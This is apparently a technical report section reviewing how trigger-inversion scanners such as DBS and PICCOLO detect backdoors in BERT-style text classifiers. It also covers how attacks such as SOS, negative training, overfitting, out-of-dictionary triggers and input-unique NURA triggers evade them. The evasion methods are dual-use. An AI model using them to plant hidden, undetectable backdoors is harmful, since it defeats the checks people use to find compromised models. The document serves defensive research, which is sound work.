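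Once one word is in place, the search will easily find the other. If *q* reaches 0.5, the gradient for "frozen" is also 0.5. The random noise could put the first word in place by luck, but not often. If each rollback amounted to choosing ten random words, it would try 45 pairs, so 200 rollbacks would cover at most 9,000 of the 466 million pairs.

The product also shrinks the region around the trigger. To reach a score of 0.8, a single-word trigger needs a weight of 0.8, a pair needs about 0.89 on each word, and a triple needs about 0.93 on each. A blend that contains a fair amount of every trigger word could therefore still have a high loss.

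This fits Shen and colleagues' explanation of why SOS is difficult for DBS. They call SOS an adaptive attack because its negative training shrinks the low-loss region around the real trigger. Training on correctly labeled examples with partial triggers raises the target-class loss at points close to the full trigger. The smooth slope that DBS needs at high temperature is then missing or very short.

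### How real models differ from the product

A transformer doesn't multiply weights in this way, and several of the differences help the defender. In the product, a word has no effect without its partner, but the trigger words of SOS and TrojanLM each have a small effect alone. DBS can follow such an effect through the probabilities, and even a small effect could be much larger than 1/30,522.

The model's response to a blend may also be out of proportion to the weights. An average of all 30,522 embeddings is a vector that never occurred in training, not a text with a tiny amount of "forest" in it. The gradient at that vector may be much larger than the product predicts, or may point towards a false solution.

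SOS could also be easier for DBS to search than the product for another reason. SOS changes only the embeddings of the trigger words, so each changed embedding might push the classifier part of the way towards the target class, even if all three are needed to change the label. DBS could then find the words one at a time by following the rise in that class's probability. This is a guess, which could be tested by measuring the loss as each trigger word is added to a clean text.

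Kaneko's experiments with PICCOLO also suggest that real models provide more information than the product does, so the table above is best read as the worst case for a gradient search.

### How DBS performed

DBS correctly classified between 90.5% and 97.5% of the TrojAI competition models, which performed sentiment analysis, named-entity recognition (marking names of people, places and so on) and question answering. UAT, a simpler method that uses gradients to choose replacement words directly, correctly classified 78.3% to 89.7%. DBS took about 200 seconds to scan a sentiment model and up to ten minutes for the others.

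Like the models in the T-Miner retests, these show no sign of negative training, so the results show that gradient search can work on text, but not how it handles a strict combination. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that trigger inversion in general gave acceptable results in more than half of the competition's rounds, and lists triggers that resemble ordinary data among the method's weaknesses.

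Shen and colleagues also tested three stealthier attacks, each with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models.

| Attack | What activates the backdoor | Decision threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | a particular sentence structure | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Combination Lock | a pattern of synonym replacements | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| SOS | several words that must appear together | 1 | 0.875 |

Combination Lock rewrites a text by replacing many words with chosen synonyms. Despite its name, it doesn't use a combination trigger in the sense of this report. *CLIBE* (2024), which introduces a detector for triggers without fixed words, explains that DBS relies on the triggered texts sharing some words. Those shared words can act as a trigger by themselves. *CLIBE* reports that DBS often fails on attacks without fixed words, so the high scores in the first two rows may not be typical.

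SOS is the only one of the three with negative training. DBS classified 35 of the 40 models correctly, much better than the product model would predict. DBS could therefore detect most of these backdoors, but Shen and colleagues don't report which words it recovered from the SOS models or how many texts those words flipped, so the result doesn't show that it could reconstruct the triggers.

### What the higher threshold means

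Shen and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 1 for SOS. A threshold chosen after seeing the losses will always look somewhat better than one fixed in advance. If the losses of the 20 backdoored and 20 clean models had come from the same distribution, the best threshold would still have averaged about 0.59 accuracy. But the chance of reaching 0.875 would have been about five in a million, so the losses of the two groups do differ.

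The bigger problem is that a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so they can't use a threshold of 0.3 for one and 1 for another. Shen and colleagues don't give the accuracy on SOS at 0.3, which was presumably lower, probably because many backdoored models had losses above 0.3. They also don't say how many clean models a threshold of 1 would have flagged in the other two tests.

Some of the change may come from the datasets rather than from negative training. The SOS models were trained on IMDB reviews and the others on the much shorter SST-2 texts, and longer reviews could raise the losses of clean and backdoored models alike. A fair comparison would require planting an ordinary three-word trigger in IMDB classifiers and scanning them with the same threshold.

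A loss of 1 is also high in absolute terms. It corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 for the target class, while a two-class model that gives each class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. DBS could therefore flag an SOS model because of a text that leaves most reviews in their original class. Such a text is evidence that something is wrong with the model, but a defender couldn't use it to block the attack. At the threshold of 0.3, the typical probability is at least 0.74, which is much closer to what a working trigger would produce.

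Shen and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries to evade the threshold by keeping the loss of the full trigger high. They changed the poisoned training so that it stopped reducing this loss below a chosen floor. With a floor of 0.5, DBS was still right for 80% to 85% of models. A floor of 1 reduced that to between 55% and 65%, but the attack success rate (ASR) also fell, to between 43% and 53%. They conclude that an attacker can't easily have both a reliable backdoor and a high loss.

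That trade-off doesn't protect against negative training, which leaves the loss of the full trigger low and makes it harder to find.

### Later tests

Xie, He and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the SOS experiment in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*. For each of several attacks, they trained 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT classifiers on IMDB reviews, then scanned them with DBS, four other existing methods and their own method, SemInv. They found SOS more resistant to these detectors than the other attacks and, like Shen and colleagues, attribute this to the backdoor needing all its trigger words.

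Xie and colleagues also question the idea that the real trigger always has the lowest loss. In one TrojAI model the planted trigger was "tale", but "marven" was better at producing the target class, so a search that minimises the loss would rank "marven" above "tale". They found that DBS often recovered tokens near the real trigger's tokens instead of the tokens themselves.

SemInv adds a penalty for candidates that make the text less fluent, which favours "tale" over "marven". Instead of using a fixed loss threshold, it shortens a candidate by 20%, 40% and 60% and measures how much its effect on the labels changes, among other checks. The shortening check might suit a strict combination, since removing one trigger word should stop the attack completely, while an accidental combination of strong words should weaken more gradually. But SemInv can only apply this check after the search has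 found a candidate containing the whole trigger, and the fluency penalty doesn't solve the weak-gradient problem.

An attacker can also weaken the gradient without negative training. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first ran DBS on 140 models from a later TrojAI round. DBS correctly classified 83% of the clean models and 69% of the backdoored ones. They then planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, training some versions more intensely than usual and others less intensely.

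For the intense version, Yan and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained for 200 passes over the data. The model overfitted to the exact trigger, and most of the gradient information disappeared from a large area around it. They report that this was the more effective way to evade DBS. Negative training should have a similar effect, since it also teaches the model to ignore inputs that are close but not identical to the trigger.

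The mild version stopped training once the backdoor worked on 70% of inputs. The area around the trigger still had useful gradients, but in one example the loss at the trigger itself was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after normal training. DBS could reach such a trigger and still reject it because the loss was above DBS's threshold. A loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with a 70% success rate. In a two-class task, every flipped text has a loss below 0.69, so the remaining 30% would need an average loss of about 15. Yan and colleagues may have measured the loss on a different scale or a different set of texts.

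In the newest results, on larger models, DBS fails on much easier triggers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, ran it on four language models they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews or questions by topic. Two were from Google's Flan-T5 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The triggers were the phrase "Tell me seriously" and the single token "mb", and the paper describes no negative training. They counted a detection as correct only if DBS also named the right target class.

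| Models | Flagged by DBS |
|---|---|
| Phrase trigger, correct target class | 79 of 240 (33%) |
| Single-token trigger, correct target class | 85 of 240 (35%) |
| Clean | 54 of 80 (68%) |

In total across the paper's eight pairings of a model with a dataset, DBS flagged clean models about twice as often as it correctly identified backdoored ones. Across seven of those pairings, it recovered only 25 of 660 tokens of the phrase (4%) and found the single token in only 11 of 220 models (5%).

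Shen and colleagues used a clean second model, which may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues assume a defender who has no clean model for the task, and they show that strongly positive or negative words can have a lower loss than the real trigger's words. Without a way to exclude these words, DBS will often settle on them. The larger vocabulary probably also makes the search harder. Qwen3 has over 150,000 tokens, and Li and colleagues searched about 58,000 of them.

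The combination can't be the main cause of DBS's poor results, because DBS did about as badly on the single token "mb" as on the phrase. DBS would almost certainly also fail on a strict combination planted in these models, but that failure would reveal little about combinations unless DBS first worked on "mb".

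## What can PICCOLO conclude from part of a trigger?

PICCOLO uses gradients to make a short list of words that are probably in the trigger, then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. It doesn't try to recover the whole trigger, and one word from a seven-word trigger can be enough to expose the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues gave up exact inversion mainly because the defender doesn't know how long the trigger is. In images, an optimiser can start with a large trigger and shrink it gradually, but a text can only lose whole words. Starting with a long text also causes false alarms, because even in a clean model it is easy to find a sequence of words that moves every review to one class. They add that transformers represent a meaningful sentence in a convoluted way, so a search for its individual words is unlikely to find them.

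### Searching for words instead of tokens

Even a single word can be hard to invert when it consists of several tokens. In model 231 of TrojAI's round 6, the trigger is "immensity", which BERT's vocabulary splits into "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues first tried to invert it with an adapted version of GBDA, a method for making adversarial inputs (altered texts that a model misclassifies). Like DBS, GBDA gives each slot a set of weights over the token vocabulary and adjusts them using gradients.

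PICCOLO tested GBDA with three neighbouring slots, one for each token of the trigger. All three slots ended up with large weights on the same tokens, "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of the ten highest-weighted tokens from each slot flipped more than 70% of the texts, while the real trigger flipped all of them. GBDA treats the slots independently, so increasing the weight of "im" in the first slot does not increase the weight of "men" in the second.

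Optimising a free embedding did even worse. The embedding itself flipped all 20 texts, but the nearest word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

PICCOLO puts the weights on whole words instead. Its dictionary has about 7,000 words, and the longest has seven tokens, so PICCOLO gives every word seven positions and fills the unused ones with padding tokens that should have little effect on the model. "Immensity" becomes four padding tokens followed by "im", "men" and "sity". Two fixed tables then convert the word weights into embeddings:

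word weights × word-to-token table × token-to-embedding table = embeddings

These are matrix multiplications, so gradients pass through them. If the weight of "immensity" rises by 0.3, its three tokens each gain 0.3 in the correct positions. The search covers 7,000 words, whereas three free token slots would allow about 2.8 × 10¹³ sequences. In model 231, the weights of the three correct tokens rose together and PICCOLO found the word.

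In round 6, GBDA missed 70 of the 187 models whose triggers contained multi-token words, and PICCOLO caught 59 of those. When Liu and colleagues switched PICCOLO back to separate tokens, its accuracy on the round 6 test set fell from 0.907 to 0.819.

### Ranking the likely words

PICCOLO searches for two words at once. It runs the search twice, with the unknown words at the beginning of the texts and then at the end, because some TrojAI triggers work only in one half. Each search makes 100 passes and tries to reduce a weighted sum of four terms:

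- the cross-entropy loss for the suspected target class, as in DBS
- a term that favours words with a strong effect on the internal numbers the classifier relies on
- a penalty when too many words in one slot have weights above 0.5
- a penalty for words that also change the output of a clean model, if the defender has one

The weights in a slot should add up to 1, because otherwise the blended embedding could be far larger than any real word's. GBDA enforces this at every pass. PICCOLO lets each weight vary separately between 0 and 1 and rescales them only every 30 passes. Liu and colleagues found that constant rescaling kept the real trigger words from reaching high weights. In model 47, whose trigger is "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances", "immune" stood out only with delayed rescaling. PICCOLO's accuracy fell from 0.907 to 0.776 when GBDA's scheme replaced its own.

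The delay might also help with a strict combination. In the product model used for DBS, the gradient for "frozen" is proportional to the weight of "forest", which is tiny when the weights across the whole vocabulary must sum to 1. Between PICCOLO's rescalings, "forest" can gain weight without taking any from other words, so the gradient for "frozen" could be larger. Liu and colleagues didn't study this effect.

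PICCOLO ranked at least one real trigger word in its top 20 for 21 of the 24 backdoored training models in round 6, while GBDA did so for 6. These counts use only the highest-ranked word of each trigger. That is the right measure for PICCOLO, which can raise an alarm from one word, but it gives little information about how often the other words ranked highly.

### Measuring how much the model relies on a word

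PICCOLO first checks whether any of its leading words work as a trigger. It keeps 20 words (190 pairs) for DistilBERT models and 40 words (780 pairs) for GPT-2 models, and inserts each word and each pair into the clean texts. If any word or pair has an ASR above 0.9, PICCOLO reports a backdoor.

This check would catch a strict pair if both words were on the list. It would miss a strict combination of three words even if all three were listed, because PICCOLO never tests three words together. The result then depends on a second check, which Liu and colleagues call word discriminativity analysis.

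The analysis uses the model's summary vector, a list of numbers (768 in BERT) that represents the whole text and from which the classifier chooses a label. PICCOLO finds which of these numbers indicate that a word is present and which most affect the classifier's output.

For example, to find where the model records "belief", PICCOLO collects the summary vectors of texts with "belief" inserted at a random position and of texts without it. It then trains a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight θ and adds up the results, so a large weight marks a number that changes when "belief" is present.

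Liu and colleagues probed an ordinary BERT for 500 random words, using 2,000 Amazon reviews that contained each word and 2,000 that didn't. The probes averaged more than 90% accuracy. A clean model therefore also encodes which words are present, so a successful probe is not evidence of a backdoor.

To find which numbers matter to the classifier, PICCOLO generates random summary vectors. In each one, it moves a single number through five values between the lowest and highest seen in real texts, while the others stay fixed. It records how far this changes the gap between the scores of the suspected target class and the original class. The average change is that number's importance, *I*. The word's discriminativity score is

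θ₁*I*₁ + θ₂*I*₂ + … + θ₇₆₈*I*₇₆₈

The score is high when the numbers that record the word are also the ones that matter most to the classifier. PICCOLO reports a backdoor if any candidate scores above 170. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold empirically and describe it as roughly the highest score any word would get in a clean model.

### One word out of seven

Model 22 of round 6 has the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from this trigger has a high ASR, so PICCOLO's first check would fail even if all seven words were on its list.

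"Discern", "belief" and "commentator" do have a high ASR together, but PICCOLO's search ranked "commentator" only 330th. A scanner that wanted to find these three words by testing every triple of the top 330 would have

330 × 329 × 328 / 6 = 5,935,160

triples to try. With 20 texts each and the 2,450 runs per second assumed earlier, this would take more than 13 hours. PICCOLO's average scan of a sentiment model took between five and nine minutes.

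Beam search, a greedy search that keeps the best few candidates at each step, would be much faster, but Liu and colleagues report that it misses "discern" at the first step because other words have a higher ASR on their own. A wider beam might keep "discern", but they don't say how wide it would need to be.

The discriminativity analysis needs only "belief", the word that PICCOLO ranked as most likely. In model 22, that word scored 193. The highest score in model 35, which is clean, was 119, for "ignite". PICCOLO could therefore flag model 22 without assembling a working trigger, though the score was only 23 points above the threshold of 170.

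Model 22 has a phrase trigger that happens to need at least three words to change most labels, but one of those words still has a strong effect inside the model.

### Results by type of trigger

The table gives the share of models that each scanner flagged in rounds 5 and 6. The last row comes from adding up the paper's false-alarm counts.

| Type of model | PICCOLO, round 5 | GBDA, round 5 | PICCOLO, round 6 | GBDA, round 6 |
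|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-character trigger | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Single-word trigger | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Phrase trigger | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Phrases were the hardest triggers for both PICCOLO and GBDA, as they were for T-Miner in round 5. In that round, PICCOLO still flagged models with phrase triggers about seven times as often as clean models, whereas GBDA flagged them only twice as often. PICCOLO caught 93% of the round 5 models that contained several triggers, because it had to find only one trigger in each.

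Removing the discriminativity analysis lowered PICCOLO's accuracy on the round 6 test set from 0.907 to 0.769. The full method detected 213 of 240 backdoored models and raised false alarms on 18 of 240 clean ones. Without the analysis, it detected 68 fewer backdoored models (145) and raised two fewer false alarms (16).

In the other 145 models, a single word or a pair had an ASR above 0.9. Only 98 models in all of round 6 have single-character or single-word triggers, so at least 47 of the 145 must have had phrase triggers, yet one or two words were enough to reach that ASR. Negative training is designed to prevent this, at least for triggers of three or more words.

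### What negative training would change

Liu and colleagues explain the discriminativity analysis by comparing two sets of training data. The probe learns from texts with and without "belief". A model with "belief" in its trigger learns from similar data, in which the texts with "belief" have the target label and most of the others keep their original labels. From this similarity, Liu and colleagues infer that the classifier will rely on much the same numbers as the probe.

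Negative training makes the two sets less alike. Suppose that for every text with both "frozen" and "forest", the attacker adds one with only "frozen" and one with only "forest", as Zhang and colleagues did for TrojanLM. Half of the added texts that contain "frozen" then keep their correct labels. If there are two classes and those labels are evenly split, 75% of the added "frozen" texts have the target label, compared with 100% under ordinary poisoning. With three trigger words, the figure is 67% if the attacker adds one text missing each word for every text with all three.

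"Frozen" is therefore still some evidence for the target class, and the network must represent it somewhere. Whether PICCOLO can detect this depends on where the network combines the words.

The classifier could combine the words' effects if it adds up word scores from the summary vector, as in the earlier toy model. "Forest" alone must then leave the total below zero, and adding "frozen" must take it above zero. So "frozen" must push the classifier towards the target class even though it never changes the label alone, and the same holds for every word of a longer combination. This helps PICCOLO, but the push can be much weaker than a phrase trigger's. If the discriminativity score falls similarly, it could easily drop below 170.

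The published formula also leaves out the direction in which the classifier reacts to each number. It defines a number's importance as the size of a change, which is never negative. Even a word that clearly pushes towards the target class may therefore get a low discriminativity score.

The model could also combine the words earlier, in the layers that produce the summary vector. Some numbers in the vector might then change with "frozen" but not affect the classifier, while others affect it strongly but change only when both words are present. PICCOLO trains its probe for "frozen" on reviews that rarely contain "forest", so the probe would give high weights to the numbers that don't affect the classifier. The score could then be no higher than in a clean model.

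The competition models may have made this second arrangement less likely. In round 5, the backdoor was in a small network on top of an unchanged language model, so that network could use only the word information an ordinary language model provides. An attacker who retrains every layer doesn't have this restriction.

PICCOLO also has to rank a trigger word highly before it can score it, and its search faces the same weak gradient as DBS.

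### Attacks designed to evade PICCOLO

Liu and colleagues tested four adaptive attacks on a total of 730 backdoored DistilBERT models. None of the four uses negative training.

The simplest attack uses trigger words that aren't in PICCOLO's dictionary. PICCOLO detected 53–58% of models attacked this way with its standard 7,000-word dictionary, and 83–87% with a larger one that included the trigger words. The largest dictionary had 21,000 words, because a bigger one didn't fit in GPU memory.

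PICCOLO caught 90% of the single-word triggers in round 6 of the competition, but only 60% of those from outside its dictionary. So most of the round 6 trigger words were probably in the dictionary, and a real attacker could easily choose words outside it.

Another attack plants two, four or eight triggers in one model and trains each to affect a different set of ten numbers in the summary vector. PICCOLO detected at least 88% of these models in every setting, but the triggers work independently rather than in combination.

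The remaining two attacks add a penalty to the poisoned training. One penalises a high discriminativity score for the trigger words. The other simulates PICCOLO's search during training and penalises the weight it gives to those words. These are the results for phrase triggers, with ten models in each row:

| What the attacker penalises | Strength of the penalty | ASR | Models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
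| Discriminativity score | 0.0001 | 0.83 | 10 |
| Discriminativity score | 0.01 | 0.76 | 9 |
| Discriminativity score | 0.1 | 0.67 | 9 |
| Weight in the search | 0.001 | 0.86 | 10 |
| Weight in the search | 0.01 | 0.81 | 8 |
| Weight in the search | 0.1 | 0.73 | 8 |
| Weight in the search | 1 | 0.69 | 7 |

Both attacks make the backdoor less reliable, and PICCOLO still detects most of the models. The penalty on the discriminativity score is the most similar of the four to negative training, since it also discourages the model from relying on single words, but it doesn't train the model on examples of partial triggers with correct labels.

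Zhang and colleagues' pairs kept a high ASR on BERT despite negative training. If negative training also lowered the discriminativity score, the attacker would probably lose much less ASR than in the table.

### Later tests

In later independent tests by Yan and colleagues, PICCOLO's results varied widely, even on triggers without negative training. It correctly classified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones from TrojAI's round 9. On the backdoored film-review classifiers that the researchers trained themselves with ordinary settings, its detection rate was close to zero.

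That training stopped once the ASR reached 70%, so even the exact trigger would often have failed PICCOLO's 90% check. This can't be the whole explanation, because training for the hate-speech classifiers followed the same stopping rule, and PICCOLO did better on them. Unlike DBS, PICCOLO was easier to evade with mild training than with intense training.

Li and colleagues also ran PICCOLO in their tests of DBS on larger language models, with the same rule for counting detections.

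| Model and task | Phrase "Tell me seriously" | Single token "mb" | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, two classes of film review | 22 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, seven question topics | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

On the small model, PICCOLO caught the phrase less often than the single token. It raised no false alarms, whereas DBS flagged seven of the same ten clean models. On Qwen3-4B, PICCOLO failed on both triggers and recovered only 3 of 60 phrase tokens. The two rows differ in model type, model size and number of classes, so they don't show which of these caused the failure. Because PICCOLO, like DBS, failed on the single token on Qwen3-4B, its phrase result on that model isn't evidence about the effect of combining words.

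*CLIBE* reports that PICCOLO's central assumption fails on backdoors that respond to features such as writing style rather than fixed trigger words. The words PICCOLO found in these models often had a low ASR, and the models weren't especially discriminative for them. On clean classifiers of toxic comments, PICCOLO tended to find universal perturbations. A strict combination does have fixed words, so these results are only indirect evidence about how PICCOLO would handle one.

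Two later studies used negative training. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, SOS resisted several detectors, including PICCOLO and GBDA. The reported measures are accuracy and F1 (which combines missed backdoors and false alarms in one number), so we can't use them to judge PICCOLO's search separately from its two checks.

On ordinary round 6 models, Xie and colleagues found that PICCOLO recovered trigger words more accurately than DBS. But the loss during PICCOLO's search followed a similar course in the clean and backdoored models they compared. They concluded that PICCOLO depends on the discriminativity analysis to tell such models apart.

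Kaneko's experiment, the other study with negative training, used PICCOLO's search only for candidates to train a second model, so it didn't test PICCOLO's own detection result. No published study appears to report discriminativity scores for the words of a strict combination.

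## What changes when the trigger is a whole sentence?

A whole sentence gives a scanner more words to look for, but each word may matter less. In some attacks, the sentence is also different every time. Even with unlimited computing power, how much trigger inversion could recover depends on what the triggered texts have in common.

| Trigger | What stays the same | What an inverter could recover at best |
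|---|---|---|
| One fixed sentence | every word | the sentence, or a fragment that works without the rest |
| A new sentence around seed words | the seed words | the seed words |
| Sentences from one generator, or in one style or grammatical form | habits of wording | a sentence that works on most texts, or words typical of the style |
| A sentence that works with only one text | its relation to that text | nothing that works on many texts |

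### One fixed sentence

A fixed sentence should be the easiest of these to invert, because the same text works on every input, but the defender doesn't know its length. In TrojAI's round 5, one trigger was the seven-word book title "Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban" and another was a 31-word quotation.

Searching for a very long text would cause the false alarms described earlier. Suppose a clean classifier gives a negative review a score of −3 for "positive", and the strongest ordinary words, such as "wonderful", each add 0.3. Five of them raise the score to −1.5, so the review stays negative, but 31 raise it to 6.3, a probability of 0.998. The inversion loss is then about 0.002, far below the threshold of 0.3 that DBS used for most attacks, so the scan would flag a model that has a universal perturbation but no backdoor.

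Inverters look for a short text and rely on the model responding to a fragment of the trigger. Xie and colleagues searched for only five tokens in every attack they tested. They found that part of a longer trigger often had a high attack success rate (ASR) by itself, as in an older attack whose trigger was a sentence about a trip to the cinema.

This can fail on the 31-word quotation from Iain M. Banks's novel *Excession* that begins "An Outside Context Problem was the sort of thing". Liu and colleagues report that PICCOLO missed most of the 19 models with this trigger. They say the length and complexity of such phrases make them hard to invert or detect.

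Most words in the quotation, such as "thing", "most" and "once", are also common, so each is weak evidence for any label, as in the common-word attack on T-Miner. The classifier could instead add up this evidence across the whole sentence. If each of the 31 words adds 0.2 in the example above, the full quotation raises the score from −3 to 3.2, and any 16 of the words can change the label. But PICCOLO searches for two words at a time, and two words from the quotation add less than "wonderful" and another strong word, so the search would select the strong words instead.

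This quotation accounts for only part of PICCOLO's difficulty with phrases in round 5, where it missed 76 of 241 models. Even if it missed all 19 models with the quotation, it still missed 57 of the other 222, a detection rate of 74%. In round 6, where the phrases were strings of random words, it detected 84%. The meaning of the phrases may explain some of the gap, but PICCOLO also did worse on single words in round 5, so the two sets of models probably differed in other ways.

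### New sentences around fixed words

If TrojanLM's seed words, such as "frozen" and "forest", are enough by themselves to activate the backdoor, an inverter doesn't have to reproduce any of the generated sentences. The search is then the same as for any other word pair, because the changing text around the words doesn't add to the number of combinations.

Whether the trigger words alone are enough to activate the backdoor depends on what the model learned. In SOS they seem to be, since different sentences with the same three words worked equally well. The answer is less clear for TrojanLM, because the classifier may also rely on the generated sentence, as the Neural Cleanse results suggested.

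Negative training only partly prevents this. It includes generated sentences with one seed word and a correct label, so a generated sentence alone can't set off the backdoor. But it doesn't include both seed words without a generated sentence, so the backdoor could still require the sentence too. In that case, an inverter might insert exactly the right two words and have no effect. Inserting only the two words into clean texts and measuring the ASR would show whether the sentence is needed.

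### Sentences that share only a generator

A classifier can learn to recognise generated text without any seed words. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave each comment to a text generator and used the generated continuation as the trigger. They tried an LSTM and a more fluent generator based on GPT-2. After they used the GPT-2 generator to poison 3% of a BERT classifier's training data, the classifier labelled 97% of toxic comments with a generated continuation as harmless.

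The topic of the continuations can't explain this. The training continuations were about subjects such as law, religion and space, while those in the test were about the military and monsters. Li and colleagues also looked at four other properties:

- **Length:** the GPT-2 continuations averaged 17.3 words, close to the 18.9 of the original comments.
- **Meaning:** some continuations contained insults and still made the comment pass as harmless.
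- **Repetition:** generated sentences repeated phrases more often than human ones.
- **Perplexity:** the averages differed between generated and human text, and the GPT-2 continuations had the lowest.

It is unclear which features the classifier used. The attack success rate rose as the continuation got longer, up to about 40 tokens, which suggests that the evidence builds up over many words.

An inverter may still find a working trigger when the trigger is a whole sentence. A sentence generated for one comment will probably also work on others, so there are many universal triggers to find. The generator may also reuse certain phrases. The LSTM, for example, often repeated "i am not sure what you are doing", and a classifier could learn that phrase as an ordinary fixed trigger.

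DBS's results on this kind of attack vary with the task. In tests reported in *CLIBE*, DBS flagged 35 of 40 backdoored BERT classifiers of SST-2 film reviews but only 6 of 40 classifiers of toxic comments. Patterns in the generator's output evidently revealed the backdoor much more often in the first task.

### Sentences that work on only one text

*Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) removes the universal triggers as well. Its attack, NURA, also uses GPT-2 to continue each text, but it adds cross-trigger training. The attacker attaches the continuation of one text to another and trains the classifier to give the second text its correct label. This is negative training for whole sentences, since a continuation must have no effect when it is attached to a text it wasn't generated from.

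The table shows how well it worked. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on texts that carry another text's trigger sentence.

| Dataset | Cross-trigger training | ASR with the text's own sentence | Accuracy with another text's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | no | 97.83% | 44.77% |
| AG News | yes | 94.32% | 91.29% |
| SST-2 | no | 99.45% | 52.49% |
| SST-2 | yes | 93.79% | 88.90% |

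SST-2 has two classes of about equal size, so a classifier that always chose the target class would be right about half the time. The 52.49% accuracy therefore means that, without cross-trigger training, almost any trigger sentence worked on almost any review. With that training, the borrowed sentences had no visible effect, given that accuracy on clean reviews was 88.13%, but ASR fell by three to six percentage points.

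Ordinary trigger inversion can't even express such a trigger, because it adds the same text to every input. Here the defender would need a rule *G* that writes a different addition for each text, and would have to minimise

average of ℓ(*f*(*x* with *G*(*x*)), *y*)

If *G* can be any rule, a low loss is no longer evidence of a backdoor, because a suitable addition can flip a clean model's prediction on almost any single text. The defender would have to restrict *G* to rules that an attacker might use but that don't flip a clean model's predictions. T-Miner's generator is one way to search for such a rule, but its diversity loss favours adding the same words every time.

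In one of NURA's published examples, the added sentence repeats the opening of a news report almost word for word. The classifier may have learned to recognise this kind of repetition, which no fixed list of words could describe. It is reasonable to infer from the borrowed-sentence results that NURA also resists inversion, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only against input filters.

### Why PICCOLO could detect grammatical triggers

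Hidden Killer uses a grammatical form as its trigger, such as a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause. A paraphrasing model turns "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The attacker doesn't choose any trigger words in advance, so we might expect a search for words to fail.

PICCOLO still did well when Liu and colleagues tested it on BERT and LSTM classifiers for three tasks. Its accuracy was between 0.90 and 1.00 for all six combinations. Overall, it detected 115 of 120 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 120 clean ones.

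The explanation is in the training data. Liu and colleagues counted twelve two-word phrases in the clean and poisoned SST-2 texts. "When you" occurred 3 times in the clean texts and 120 times in the poisoned ones. The table shows the total counts by first word.

| Opening word | Phrases counted | Occurrences in clean texts | Occurrences in poisoned texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when" | 6 | 15 | 454 |
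| "if" | 3 | 26 | 238 |
| "as" | 3 | 21 | 197 |

"When you" accounts for only 120 of the 889 occurrences in the poisoned texts, so most triggered texts don't contain it. But a scanner only needs a phrase that nearly always comes with the target label, and about 98% of the uses of "when you" did. The classifier could therefore treat "when you" as a trigger by itself, and PICCOLO could find it like any other short phrase.

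Combination Lock had the same weakness. Its trained rewriting model turns "almost gags on its own gore" into "practically gags around its own gore", for example. PICCOLO detected this attack with an accuracy between 0.90 and 0.95. From eight of the backdoored models, Liu and colleagues recovered 17 words that flipped every text in a test set. These words were much more common in the poisoned training texts than in the clean ones.

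Both attacks had created many independent word triggers (an OR) by accident.

### When the word trigger disappears

A rewriting attack leaves a word trigger only if some word or short phrase becomes strong evidence for the target class. An attacker could prevent this with negative training on sentences like "I laughed when you fell", which contains "when you" but doesn't open with a subordinate clause. If the attacker added 120 such sentences with correct labels, split evenly between two classes, the share of "when you" texts with the target label would fall from about 98% to 75%, and more examples would lower it further. The model would then have to learn the position of the clause as well as its opening words. Liu and colleagues didn't test Hidden Killer with this kind of training.

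Even without it, PICCOLO's success may not be reliable. *CLIBE* repeated the test with 40 backdoored BERT classifiers of SST-2 reviews and the same kind of grammatical trigger. PICCOLO flagged 10% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones, so it was no better than chance.

*CLIBE* attributes the difference to the clean texts used in the search. It reports that PICCOLO finds effective words only with certain texts, and that randomly chosen texts have less than a 5% chance of giving an ASR of 0.8. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose texts to suit it.

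Two other differences probably contributed. The retest judged PICCOLO by the ASR of the words it found, apparently without the discriminativity score that caught many phrase triggers in round 6. Liu and colleagues' models had also probably seen a larger share of rewritten texts than *CLIBE*'s, which would have made the phrases a stronger signal. *CLIBE* used a poisoning rate of 10%, while Liu and colleagues counted 889 phrases and list 6,921 clean texts, a ratio of about 13%.

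Writing styles vary even more in how many distinctive words they contain. *CLIBE* tested formal, lyrical and poetic styles. DBS flagged all 40 backdoored RoBERTa classifiers trained on SST-2, but none of the 40 trained on toxic comments. A word search can easily detect a style with a few distinctive words, but it may find nothing if the style shows mainly in rhythm or sentence length.

A defender could also search styles directly by rewriting clean texts in each one and checking whether their labels change. Testing 100 styles on 40 texts takes 4,000 classifier runs, plus the time to rewrite the texts. That is far fewer runs than testing every candidate pair of words would take. But an attacker can train a private rewriting model, as in Combination Lock, and the defender's list won't include its style.

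### Searching for triggers that read naturally

Xie and colleagues designed SemInv for triggers that fit the meaning of a text. They criticise PICCOLO and DBS for ignoring whether a candidate reads naturally, and for relying on cut-offs that don't separate clean models from backdoored ones. If *S*(*x*) measures how improbable a language model finds a text *x*, the loss with SemInv's fluency penalty is

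inversion loss + 0.1 × ( |*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with *t*)| + *S*(*t*) )

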